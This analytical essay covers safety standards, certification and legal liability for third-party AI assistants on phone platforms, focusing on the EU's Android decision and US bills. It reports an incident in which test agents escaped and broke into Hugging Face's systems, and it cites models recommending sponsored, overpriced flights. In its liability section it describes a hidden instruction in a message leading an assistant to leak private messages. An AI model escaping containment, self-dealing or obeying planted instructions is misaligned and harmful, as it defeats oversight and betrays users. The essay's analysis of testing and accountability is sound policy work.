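H = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

If everyone uses a default model that fails 0.1 percent of the time, H is 0.1 percent. If 5 percent of users then move to a model that fails 4 percent of the time, H roughly triples to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.295 percent. The table shows H if they move to other models instead. All the rates are invented.

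| Failure rate of the model that 5 percent of users choose | Overall failure rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 0.295 percent | Almost three times as high |
| 0.3 percent | 0.110 percent | 10 percent higher |
| 0.1 percent | 0.100 percent | None |
| 0.02 percent | 0.096 percent | 4 percent lower |

When the default model is already good, a small group of users who switch can do much more harm than good. If one user in twenty switched, even a perfect model could reduce total failures by only 5 percent. This is the best argument for a minimum standard. If the default failed 0.1 percent of the time and a regulator would accept a 10 percent rise in total failures, the regulator could admit any model that failed no more than 0.3 percent of the time, whichever one those users preferred.

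The argument reverses if the default is the more dangerous model. Suppose the default fails 4 percent of the time, and 5 percent of users switch to a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time. Those users are much safer, but the overall failure rate falls only from 4 percent to about 3.8 percent because everyone else still uses the default. Improving the default to 0.1 percent would cut the overall rate by more than 97 percent. A minimum standard that applied only to third-party models would not cover the default, which causes almost all the failures in this example.

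The formula assumes that everyone makes the same kinds of requests, which is unlikely. Some people would choose a permissive model because the default had refused them. If the 5 percent who move to the worst model make dangerous requests ten times as often as other users, the number of failures rises about fourteenfold instead of threefold. Parents who choose a strict model for their children would have the opposite effect.

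An average is also the wrong measure for the rarest and worst harms. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one model that will help, so the available model with the weakest safeguards determines the risk. Removing that model from a phone's menu may not stop them, because they can download an open-weight model and run it on a computer. A platform's minimum standard does more for people who are not trying to misuse a model, such as a teenager in distress or someone whose assistant a stranger has hijacked by email.

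### Training, contracts and app-store review

The first place to enforce a minimum standard is the vendor's training, which protects people on every platform that offers the model. EU law already requires some of this work. As Apple notes, the AI Act makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. But training only makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, a jailbreak can defeat it, and the vendor may weaken it in the next version. A small company that builds its assistant on a rented model cannot change that training.

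A large platform could also use its training requirements for vendors to spread its own views. Vendors prefer to train one model for all their customers, so if Google or Apple refused any model that discussed a disputed subject, a vendor might remove that subject for everyone, including people who don't use the platform.

A platform can use its contract with a vendor to ban certain uses, require reports of serious incidents and reserve the right to remove an assistant that causes harm. The contract cannot block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, and the platform may learn of a breach only from press reports. Platforms can also easily abuse vague terms to exclude competitors. Meta removed every rival general-purpose assistant from WhatsApp by rewriting its terms, and a platform could use a clause against "harmful" products to do the same and cite safety as the reason.

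App-store reviewers check an assistant before people can install it, and they can find malware, false descriptions and permissions the product doesn't need. But they review one version of the app, while the model usually runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can replace it without another review. Review also misses apps that people install from outside the store. A store owner that sells its own assistant can also reject a rival's update or delay it for weeks.

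According to Home Assistant, from 2027 Google will require every Android developer, including those outside its store, to verify their identity before anyone can install their apps. That should make it harder for a banned fraudster to return under a new name, but identity checks don't test how an assistant behaves. Home Assistant is sceptical of the plan, and a campaign called Keep Android Open opposes it.

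### Filters and limits on actions

A platform can also run a filter, usually a smaller model that checks each request and answer and blocks any that violate the minimum standard. One filter can cover every model the platform offers, including a new one with poor training. Filters work best on material that looks much the same each time, such as known illegal images. They do worse with slang, less common languages and requests that someone has split into innocent-looking parts.

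When dangerous answers are rare, a filter can block far more harmless answers than dangerous ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous answers but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A nurse who asks about overdoses would often have harmless answers blocked. Making the filter less sensitive would block fewer harmless answers but let more dangerous ones through.

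Filters also carry the greatest risk of imposing the platform's views. Whoever sets the filter decides what every model may discuss, so models from twenty vendors with different outlooks could all be blocked from the same subjects. The platform would also process everything people said to its competitors' models. A filter that ran on the phone, reported nothing and covered only a short published list of subjects would avoid most of these problems, but it would catch less.

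A platform can limit an assistant's actions, for example by requiring confirmation before a payment, without judging the model's opinions. These limits work whether the assistant misunderstood the request, followed a prompt injection or came from a criminal, but they cannot detect bad advice or a message that the user approved without reading. Outsiders could count the interruptions to check whether a platform interrupts rival assistants more often than its own.

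Denying a feature to rivals can reduce safety. Google's wake-word system runs its first stage of listening in an isolated process that has no network connection. Home Assistant's developers would have preferred this safer method, but Google reserved it for itself and phone makers. Home Assistant had to listen through its own app instead, which needed constant, full access to the microphone. Battery use rose from about 1 percent to 15 percent, and users had to trust the developers not to record them.

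### How Android's certification scheme would work

Certification combines several of these checks by having someone examine the assistant and its developer before the phone grants access. The July decision lets Google require certification for five of the 11 Android features: screen automation, structured integration with apps, control of the phone's settings, central access to app data, and context-aware intelligence.

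The European Commission says it allows this as an exception because these features are so sensitive. Google's conditions must be objective, apply to everyone alike and concern privacy, security or integrity. Google cannot add commercial requirements, such as a minimum number of users. Services that do not use AI can ask for the same features through a separate process.

An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Ribera Martínez quotes several of the conditions in her July analysis for Wolters Kluwer. The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" to interpret what a user wants and act on it. It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them.

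These conditions mainly set a minimum standard for how an assistant handles data and takes actions. An assistant could probably meet them all and still give a teenager dangerous advice about suicide. On Android, protection against that kind of failure still comes from the vendor's training of the model, the app store's rules and the law.

Vendors can get their certificate from Google or from an independent company that Google has approved (a "trusted certification authority" in the decision). Google must publish draft terms for the whole scheme by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment must finish within four weeks. A vendor that applied on the first day would have its answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before the August deadline for opening the features. If it failed, it could fix the fault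 and try once more before the deadline.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users immediate harm. According to Ribera Martínez, Google can revoke certificates too, and it appoints the body that hears appeals.

The other six features need no certificate. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026), Kleidermacher and Liderman, who both work on Android security at Google, object most strongly to including ambient data in this group. They argue that any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is what makers of malware want. The Commission answers that rivals must meet the same conditions on consent and user awareness as Google does. Consent is a weak protection here, for the reasons Apple gave. An app that can listen and use the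 internet can also leak a conversation without interacting with another app.

### What changed between April and July

The European Commission's April draft put openness first, proposing equal access for all apps with no extra settings or obstacles for users. The draft also barred Google from limiting a feature to certain purposes, as Ribera Martínez explained in Wolters Kluwer at the time. It allowed some vetting, but only if independent third parties carried it out, Google's own apps were vetted too, and it covered only apps from the Google Play Store. Apple called these terms unworkable.

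| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the five most sensitive features | Any app, for any purpose | Certified assistants, and other services that apply separately, if Google sets up the scheme |
| Who does the vetting | Neutral third parties | Google, or certifiers that Google approves |
| Who decides disputes | An independent mechanism | A body that Google appoints |
| How Google can remove a harmful assistant | Apple found no clear procedure | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
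| Whether users can let in an unvetted app | Yes, by giving consent | Yes, according to Kleidermacher and Liderman |

The last row could matter most. If users can override certification, it strongly warns them against uncertified software but doesn't block it. Kleidermacher and Liderman call this a gift to scammers, who often stay on the phone and coach a victim through each screen. But the override also prevents Google from shutting out a competitor completely, and it lets hobbyists run software that nobody has paid to certify. A one-day wait before the override took effect would keep most of that freedom while disrupting scams that depend on urgency.

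### Excluding bad actors and judging competitors

Apple complained that the draft would have required Google to serve everyone. It could see no way for Google to cut off a company, even one Google knew was breaking the law. A simple game could have requested permission to listen through the microphone or control other apps. Apple also objected to letting outsiders vet apps, because if an app they had approved hurt someone, nobody would know whether to blame the certifier, the developer or the platform.

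The July decision addresses much of this complaint, since Google can now demand a certificate and suspend an assistant that misbehaves. It does not address Apple's main example, which was that a dishonest developer might use Google's on-device models for something like fake nudes. Those models are not among the five restricted features, but Google had already opened them to other developers before the decision, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

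Google will judge certificate applications from companies it competes with, and Ribera Martínez, in Wolters Kluwer, thinks the conditions are too vague to restrain it. For example, "adequately hardened" has no measurable test. The five restricted features are the ones a rival most needs, because they let it understand what the user is doing and act on it. Gemini keeps its biggest advantages over a rival until that rival has a certificate.

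She has similar doubts about suspension. The decision does not specify how strong the "consistent body of evidence" must be, and Google assembles that evidence. She compares this power to Play Protect, Google's scanner for harmful Android apps, which has a record of flagging harmless ones. A false alarm does Google little harm, but a week without access to its users' apps could put a new company out of business, even if it won the appeal.

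The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, in which it wrote that the choice of who benefits from interoperability "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Requiring a developer to keep up with new threats is close to requiring that Google trust that developer, and the Commission did not accept distrust as a reason from Apple.

Kleidermacher and Liderman object on Google's behalf that an outside certifier could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. They want Google to make the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation, and to treat outside assessments as advice. They argue that Google sees attacks across all of Android and has to answer to users when something goes wrong.

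Both criticisms have some basis because they concern different stages. Google writes the conditions, selects the certifiers and appoints the appeal body, but it may have no say when a certifier approves a particular rival. Google's proposal would remove that limit and leave the conditions vague, which is the worst combination for competitors. If the conditions were precise, it would matter much less who applied them.

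Outside certifiers have conflicts of interest as well. A vendor that pays for its own assessment will look for a lenient certifier, and Google is right to want some protection against that. Employees of DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and other product-testing firms signed Google's statement. They know the subject well, and they could also earn money from a larger certification system.

Home Assistant's Android developer argues in Home Assistant's article that these dangers predate the decision, since Gemini could already read the screen and operate apps. The decision changes who else may do so. On this view, the safeguards are reasonable as long as Google has to meet them too. The April draft would have required any vetting to apply to Google as well, but the Commission's account of the July scheme describes certification only for third-party apps.

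### What a testable standard would look like

The Commission set more precise conditions the same day in its companion decision on Google's search data. PPC Land (2026) reports that a company can receive the data if it has run a search engine in the EU for two years, or if it is newer and has raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. An independent auditor must inspect each recipient within six months and then every year.

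Anyone can check those numbers, but they mostly measure size. A careful company with €5 million would fail a test that a careless one with €60 million would pass. The ban on commercial requirements rightly keeps such thresholds out of the Android scheme. The repeated audits are worth copying, because an assistant that is safe at one audit may not be safe six months later.

A useful test of whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" would measure its behaviour. A certifier could install the assistant on an ordinary Android phone and give it thousands of everyday tasks, such as finding a flight time or paying a bill. Emails, web pages and calendar invitations would contain hidden instructions. The certifier would record how often the assistant sent data to the wrong place or did something the user had not requested, and compare the result with a published limit.

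The more tests an assistant passes, the stronger the evidence that it rarely fails. An assistant that fails 0.1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing all of about 3,000 independent tests. A certifier that saw no failures in 3,000 such tests could therefore be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.1 percent.

However, requiring a perfect score would be unfair to good assistants. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the limit, would still have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests. If the certifier ran 10,000 tests and allowed up to four failures, it could be about as confident that an assistant that passed met the limit, and the good assistant would pass more than 99 percent of the time. Software can run most of these tests, so four weeks should be enough.

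Choosing the limit is harder. Skilled attackers sometimes beat even the most resistant model in the injection competition, so a very strict limit on how often such attacks succeed might exclude every assistant on the market. Requiring rivals only to match Gemini would be fair to them but would set a low standard if Gemini were weak. The better rule is one published limit that Gemini must also meet, with results for Gemini and its rivals made public. If Google then set the limit impossibly high, Gemini would lose access to the features too.

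Instead of judging whether a developer "remains abreast" of new threats, which is a matter of opinion, a certifier can check that the company has a public address for reporting flaws and fixed the last serious one within, for example, 14 days. "Advanced reasoning capabilities" should not be a safety condition, because it could exclude a simple assistant that only sends messages and sets alarms, which may be safer than a more capable one.

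Kleidermacher and Liderman would reply that nobody knows enough yet to write such tests. The European standards body ETSI published its baseline security standard for AI only in December 2025, and they say it does not cover the particular risks of agents. Vendors could also train their assistants to pass a fixed test without making them safer. But Google would have to judge applicants with the same immature knowledge, so this justifies revising the tests often but does not justify secrecy. A certifier could publish its method and its limits, keep the individual attacks secret until it used them, and replace them every few months.

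Suspension needs its own rules, because a dangerous assistant must not stay on millions of phones while a committee reviews the case. Google could suspend an assistant immediately but would have to give the vendor its evidence within a day, in enough detail for an independent certifier to reproduce the fault. If the certifier could not reproduce it within a week, the vendor would automatically regain access. Someone other than Google should appoint the people who hear the vendor's appeal.

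Updates are the hardest part of any such scheme. Grok's instructions changed within days in 2025, and many assistants let users switch models themselves. If every change required a new four-week assessment, a vendor that updated its model monthly would almost always be either offering an uncertified version or delaying fixes. A certifier could instead rerun the automated tests overnight after each change of model or instructions, and repeat the full assessment only when an assistant requests new permissions.

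## Who answers when a third-party model causes harm

Suppose the rival assistant in the flight example sends the friend the new time but also forwards all twelve messages to a stranger. In one of them, the friend mentions an illness that few people know about. The user sees only that the friend has the new time. A week later, the stranger threatens to reveal the illness unless the friend pays €2,000.

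The friend has never used the assistant and doesn't know which companies were involved. A small vendor built the assistant on a model rented from a larger company. The phone's operating system supplied the messages, and a messaging app sent them. Each company can blame the others, and all of them can blame the stranger or the user.

### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | What might have happened | Record that would show it | Who probably holds the record |
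|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It misunderstood the request and chose the wrong recipient | The text it received, its output and its version | The vendor or its model supplier |
| The vendor's instructions | A faulty instruction told the model to copy messages to another number | The instructions in force that day | The vendor |
| The platform's interface | It supplied the wrong number or sent more than the assistant requested | Each request and reply, with the time | The platform or the phone |
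| Another app | A contacts app stored the stranger's number under the friend's name | The data that the app supplied | The app's developer or the phone |
| An attacker | One of the messages contained a hidden instruction | The original message | The user or the messaging service |
| The user's permission | The user approved the message without reading it | The wording on the screen and the user's response | The platform or the vendor |

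Several of these can be true at once. The stranger may have hidden an instruction in a message, and the model may have followed it because the vendor had no filter. The platform may have let the assistant write to an unknown number without asking the user. Courts can often hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so the friend doesn't have to find a single culprit but must still show what at least one company did wrong.

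### Finding the cause

An investigator would need the exact text the model received, including the user's request, the vendor's instructions and the messages. They would also need the model's version, the exchanges between the assistant and the phone, and the wording of any permission. They would need reliable timestamps to tell whether the user gave permission before the assistant sent the messages.

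With these records, the investigator could run the request again. If the model forwarded the inbox in 30 of 100 reruns, but never did so after the investigator removed one sentence from the stranger's message, that sentence was almost certainly the trigger. If ten competing models ignored the same sentence, the vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could have prevented the leak.

If a model makes a particular mistake 3 percent of the time, an investigator needs about 100 reruns for a 95 percent chance of reproducing it. Reruns are impossible if the supplier has retired that version of the model and kept no copy.

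The vendor usually holds the most useful records, which are also the ones most likely to damage its defence. The friend being blackmailed has only the threat as evidence. If the vendor used sealed servers, there may be no record of what the model read.

Even a technology company may need the vendor's help to trace an agent. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. The research organisation METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so much of the investigation remained after the vendor was identified.

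A phone could keep a log that would reveal any later changes to it. Each entry would contain the time, the app involved and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing even one letter of the text would change the hash. Each entry would also contain the previous entry's hash, so removing or rewriting an entry would create a mismatch with the next one. The text itself could stay encrypted on the phone for a few months. Because the platform writes the logging software, the vendor should receive a copy of each hash as the phone creates it, so that neither company could later change its account unnoticed.

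Asking the assistant why it forwarded the messages is a poor substitute for a log. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, and it can be plausible but wrong. An assistant that had followed a hidden instruction might reply that the user wanted a backup. The reasoning a model writes before acting is somewhat better evidence, but it can also omit the real cause. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

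### What the friend could claim in the EU

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what companies do before anything goes wrong. A provider is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for something other than personal, non-professional activity. The small vendor is therefore the assistant's provider and the larger company is the model's provider, but the user is not a deployer. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models for companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

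The Act's main rules on logs cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must keep the logs these systems automatically generate for at least six months. An assistant that reads messages and reports a flight time probably isn't high-risk, so these rules would not help the friend. They also don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

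The AI Act also gives victims no right to compensation. The friend could complain to a national authority, but any fine would go to the state. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The friend's best claim is probably under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under that law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The vendor is probably a controller because it decided how its assistant would use messages. Its model supplier is probably a processor, unless the supplier also uses the messages for its own purposes, such as training.

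The platform's legal role depends on how it provides access. An operating system that only enforces permissions on the phone may be neither a controller nor a processor. A broker that decides which messages to release looks more like a controller, so a platform that requires brokered access may take on more legal responsibility.

People can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, including distress, even if they have no contract with the company. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the person harmed can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful hack does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. But the company has to prove its security was appropriate, which would be difficult for a vendor that kept no records.

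The new Product Liability Directive would make proof easier, but only for certain losses. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an assistant, can be liable too.

Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it without excessive difficulty. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a criminal exploited the defect.

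However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. A loss of privacy doesn't qualify on its own, and neither does a purely financial loss such as the €2,000. If the assistant had deleted the user's family photographs, the user might have a claim. The friend would have one only if the leak had caused something like diagnosed depression.

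A platform that sells a third-party model under its own name has more responsibility, because the directive treats it as the manufacturer. So Microsoft would find it harder to blame Anthropic for a defect in Copilot than Google would to blame a rival for a defect in an assistant the user had installed on Android. The directive doesn't cover products already on the market by the deadline, although a later update that substantially changed an assistant might bring it under the new rules.

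### What the friend could claim in the United States

American product liability law usually covers physical injuries and damaged property, so it doesn't fit this leak well. To sue for negligence, the friend would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the loss. Many states restrict negligence claims when the only harm is financial loss or distress. State privacy and consumer protection laws may help more. The user could also sue for breach of contract, but the vendor's terms may cap damages or require private arbitration.

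Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may protect some of the companies, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The messaging service that delivered the stranger's hidden instruction could probably rely on it. The vendor has a weaker defence, because its own software chose the recipient and forwarded the messages.

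Section 230's protection is even less certain when what an assistant writes harms someone. The law does not protect a company that helped create the harmful content, and an assistant generates its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not protect generative AI, but courts have not settled the question.

Some members of Congress want liability rules written for AI. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, with the long title *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee classifies AI systems as products and sets separate liability rules for developers and deployers. In March 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported on a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would give AI developers a duty of care and phase out protections for companies that host users'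 content. According to PYMNTS, the draft would let users or the government sue over harms including financial loss and mental anguish. The friend suffered both of these harms but was not a user. Congress has passed neither proposal.

### What the Character.AI cases show

The best-known American case about responsibility for a chatbot concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Google did not run the app, but the founders had developed chatbots there before starting the company. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology and rehired the founders.

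In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) to continue. The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so its order shows which arguments could succeed if she proved her facts but does not establish those facts.

The court accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if it had contributed its technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating it. Google would not be liable on that basis if the developer had only used similar technology that Google had made public. Garcia also alleged that Google had aided the developer's wrongdoing, which required her to show that Google actually knew about the danger and gave substantial help. Routine business services would not count as substantial help, but Garcia alleged that Google had adapted its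 cloud services to the developer's needs. She also alleged that Google employees had warned about the underlying technology.

The court treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. It also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk that they were able to control. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) takes the order as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, so the order contains little about Section 230.

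Google rejected the comparison with a component maker. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the Character.AI app or any part of it. But few suppliers have ties to a customer as close as those Goldman lists in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*: technology developed at Google, a licence, the hiring of key engineers and cloud services.

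If an American court applied the same reasoning to the leaked messages, a supplier that had adapted its model for the assistant would face more risk than one that rented the same model to everyone. The order is a weaker guide to the platform's position. Character.AI was available in Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store, but Garcia did not sue Apple. The court kept Google in the case because of the technology and cloud services it had allegedly supplied, and did not rely on its store.

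The defendants settled before Garcia's allegations went to trial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle in January 2026. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, so the size of any payment by Google is unknown.

Someone who wins a case against a small vendor may never receive the money, which is a strong reason to sue a larger company as well. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it had been worth over $1 billion in 2023. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,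 citing legal and operational woes* (2026), Character.AI's chief executive attributes the company's difficulties partly to legal and regulatory problems.

A company that supplies the model behind its own platform's assistant has no outside vendor to blame when the assistant causes harm. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a lawsuit by a North Carolina couple who allege that Gemini, on school-issued Chromebooks, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. Google is both the model's vendor and the platform's owner.

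### The right to bring an agent

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let Americans bring their own agents to large platforms and would regulate those agents in return. Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026. It builds on his earlier ACCESS Act and, less directly, on the middleware proposals for social media. He introduced the bill on 21 July without a co-sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

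The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) covers consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These include social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services, so ChatGPT would probably have to admit other companies' agents. A user could authorise one or more agents to handle online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the user, with no more access than the user has.

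Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents and give competitors access equivalent to what their own agents get. They could charge for heavy use, but only in reasonable proportion to cost, complexity and risk. That would make it difficult for them to use a fee as a substitute for a ban, which the European Commission suspects Meta of doing on WhatsApp.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. It would instead give agents a separate means of access. The bill's right mainly covers accounts on online services, and does not clearly require Apple or Google to open a phone's microphone or wake word, as the EU's Android decision does.

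### Registration and certification

Every provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, before its agent could use the interfaces. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, and either it or a certification body would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft does not specify whether an agent could operate during the evaluation. Even people who built an agent for their own use would have to register, which may discourage hobbyists.

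Independent certification bodies could check agents against published standards. The FTC could not recognise a body that a single provider or platform owned or controlled, or that earned most of its revenue from one. But a certifier could earn all its revenue from the industry as a whole.

Certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would assume that a certified agent met its duties unless someone proved otherwise. This would give vendors a good reason to seek certification. It would also make the contents of the vendor's records more important, because anyone challenging a certified agent would need evidence.

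Platforms could exclude an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if its users had withdrawn consent. They could also deny access to an agent that failed published privacy and security standards. The platform would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, though that period is provisional in the draft. The provider could appeal to the FTC. This procedure is fairer than the one on Android, where Google can suspend assistants and also appoints the body that hears appeals.

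### Duties of loyalty and record-keeping

The draft would require agents to protect users' data and use it only for the services users requested. Agents could not sell the data or use it for advertising. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. These duties resemble those of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must put a client's interests first. Users could not waive these duties by accepting terms of service.

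A duty of loyalty could limit vendor bias that remains when users choose their own model. An agent would probably violate it by recommending a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price, as many models did in the experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) suggests that vendors could still earn commissions if their agents did not put the user's interests second. That condition would be easy to apply when one flight costs twice as much as another, but much harder when the two are nearly the same.

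An agent would also have to record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request. In the flight example, the records would show that the assistant forwarded twelve messages, along with the time and the stranger's number. But the draft requires records only of actions, so the records might not include the hidden instruction or the rest of what the model read. Users could have records deleted, which protects their privacy but can destroy evidence that a friend needs.

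The draft lets an agent pass its authority to another company's AI system only if the user expressly agrees and the other system accepts the same duties. It is unclear whether renting a model counts as passing on authority. If it does, a small vendor would need its users' express agreement to use a supplier's model, and the supplier would have to accept duties to people it had never dealt with.

### Who would pay under the bill

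The draft would give the friend little help because its duties protect an agent's user, and only the FTC could enforce them. Users could file complaints but would get no new right to sue. Another Warner bill introduced the same day, the SAFE AI Act, would let people sue if someone used their likeness to produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

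The provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agent complied. The draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", so a single leak might not be enough for a penalty. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, a repeated leak affecting 1,000 users could cost the provider about $53 million, none of which would automatically go to the victims.

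Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority or an attacker manipulates it. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected, and the bill doesn't specify whether the user has to pay. The draft bill would create a working group on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but the group's stated purpose is to prevent harm to businesses and the government and doesn't mention users or their friends.

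State law would still apply unless it conflicted with the Act. The friend could therefore sue for negligence, and might cite the Act's duties as evidence of what a careful vendor should have done.

### Goodman's objections

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers University law professor Goodman (2026) supports the bill's aim but doubts that regulators can enforce it yet. Goodman argues that nobody can reliably record why an agent acted as it did. When several agents work together, it may also be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Goodman does not consider these problems a reason to abandon the bill, because Congress could help develop the missing auditing methods and standards.

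This objection is strongest if the law requires an explanation. The draft requires only a list of actions, which existing software can record. If the record also included what the model read, investigators could rerun the request and test possible causes without trusting the agent's explanation. That would be much harder with several agents, since investigators would need records from all of them and might have to recreate their exchanges in the same order.

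Goodman also questions how an agent would know what is in its user's interest. People care about price, quality, status and ethics, and these can conflict. An agent might book a direct flight for a user who usually picks the cheapest one, because the user is travelling to a funeral. If the airline also pays the vendor a commission, it may be impossible to tell a reasonable guess from disloyalty.

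A single booking will rarely show whether a commission influenced an agent's choice, but many bookings could. An auditor could send the agent 1,000 similar requests, half with a commission from one airline and half without. If the agent chose that airline 60 percent of the time with the commission and 40 percent without, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This test would be better at detecting self-dealing than at detecting when the agent misjudges what an individual user wants.

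The third objection, from Goodman, is that the bill relies too much on the FTC's independence, especially in its registration requirement. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could therefore press the FTC to delay or remove a vendor whose model gave unwelcome political answers. Fukuyama had a similar fear about an agency for middleware. Independent certifiers would help only partly, because the FTC would decide which ones to recognise and hear appeals.

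Goodman describes the bill as limited to commerce, a limit that would avoid the most serious conflicts over free speech. But the June draft also lets agents manage users' posts and interactions on social media, so the risk of political pressure is greater than it would be for shopping agents alone.

### Three rules for the platform

The law could make a platform liable for all harm from the models it admits, only for harm caused by faults in its own interface, or only for harm that continues after someone warns it. An invented example shows how these rules affect a platform's willingness to admit rivals. A rival assistant has 100,000 users, and each year one user in 1,000 suffers a leak that costs €5,000. The 100 leaks cost €500,000 in total, or €5 per user. The platform's interface causes ten of the leaks. The leaks are spread evenly over the year, and the platform receives convincing evidence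 of the danger after six months.

| Rule | What the platform would owe | Likely effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for every model it admits | €500,000 | It refuses rivals, charges them or admits only large vendors |
| Liable only for its own interface | €50,000 | It has little legal reason to refuse anyone |
| Liable once warned | Nothing if it suspends the assistant immediately, or €250,000 if it does nothing | It admits rivals but may remove them too quickly |

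Making the platform liable for every model would help victims most. The friend could sue one large company without first finding the cause, even if the vendor were bankrupt. The platform would also have a reason to test models and reject dangerous ones. But if admitting the rival earned the platform only €2 per user, liability would make it lose €3 on each. A platform with its own assistant may earn nothing from admitting a rival, so even a small liability would give it a reason to refuse. If the Digital Markets Act required access, the platform would be paying for mistakes by companies it could not turn away.

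If the platform were liable only for its own interface, it would pay for harm it can control. This fits the reasoning in the Garcia order, which based the duty of care partly on control of the risk. But under this rule, a platform could keep offering an assistant it knew to be dangerous, and victims' compensation would depend on the vendor's ability to pay.

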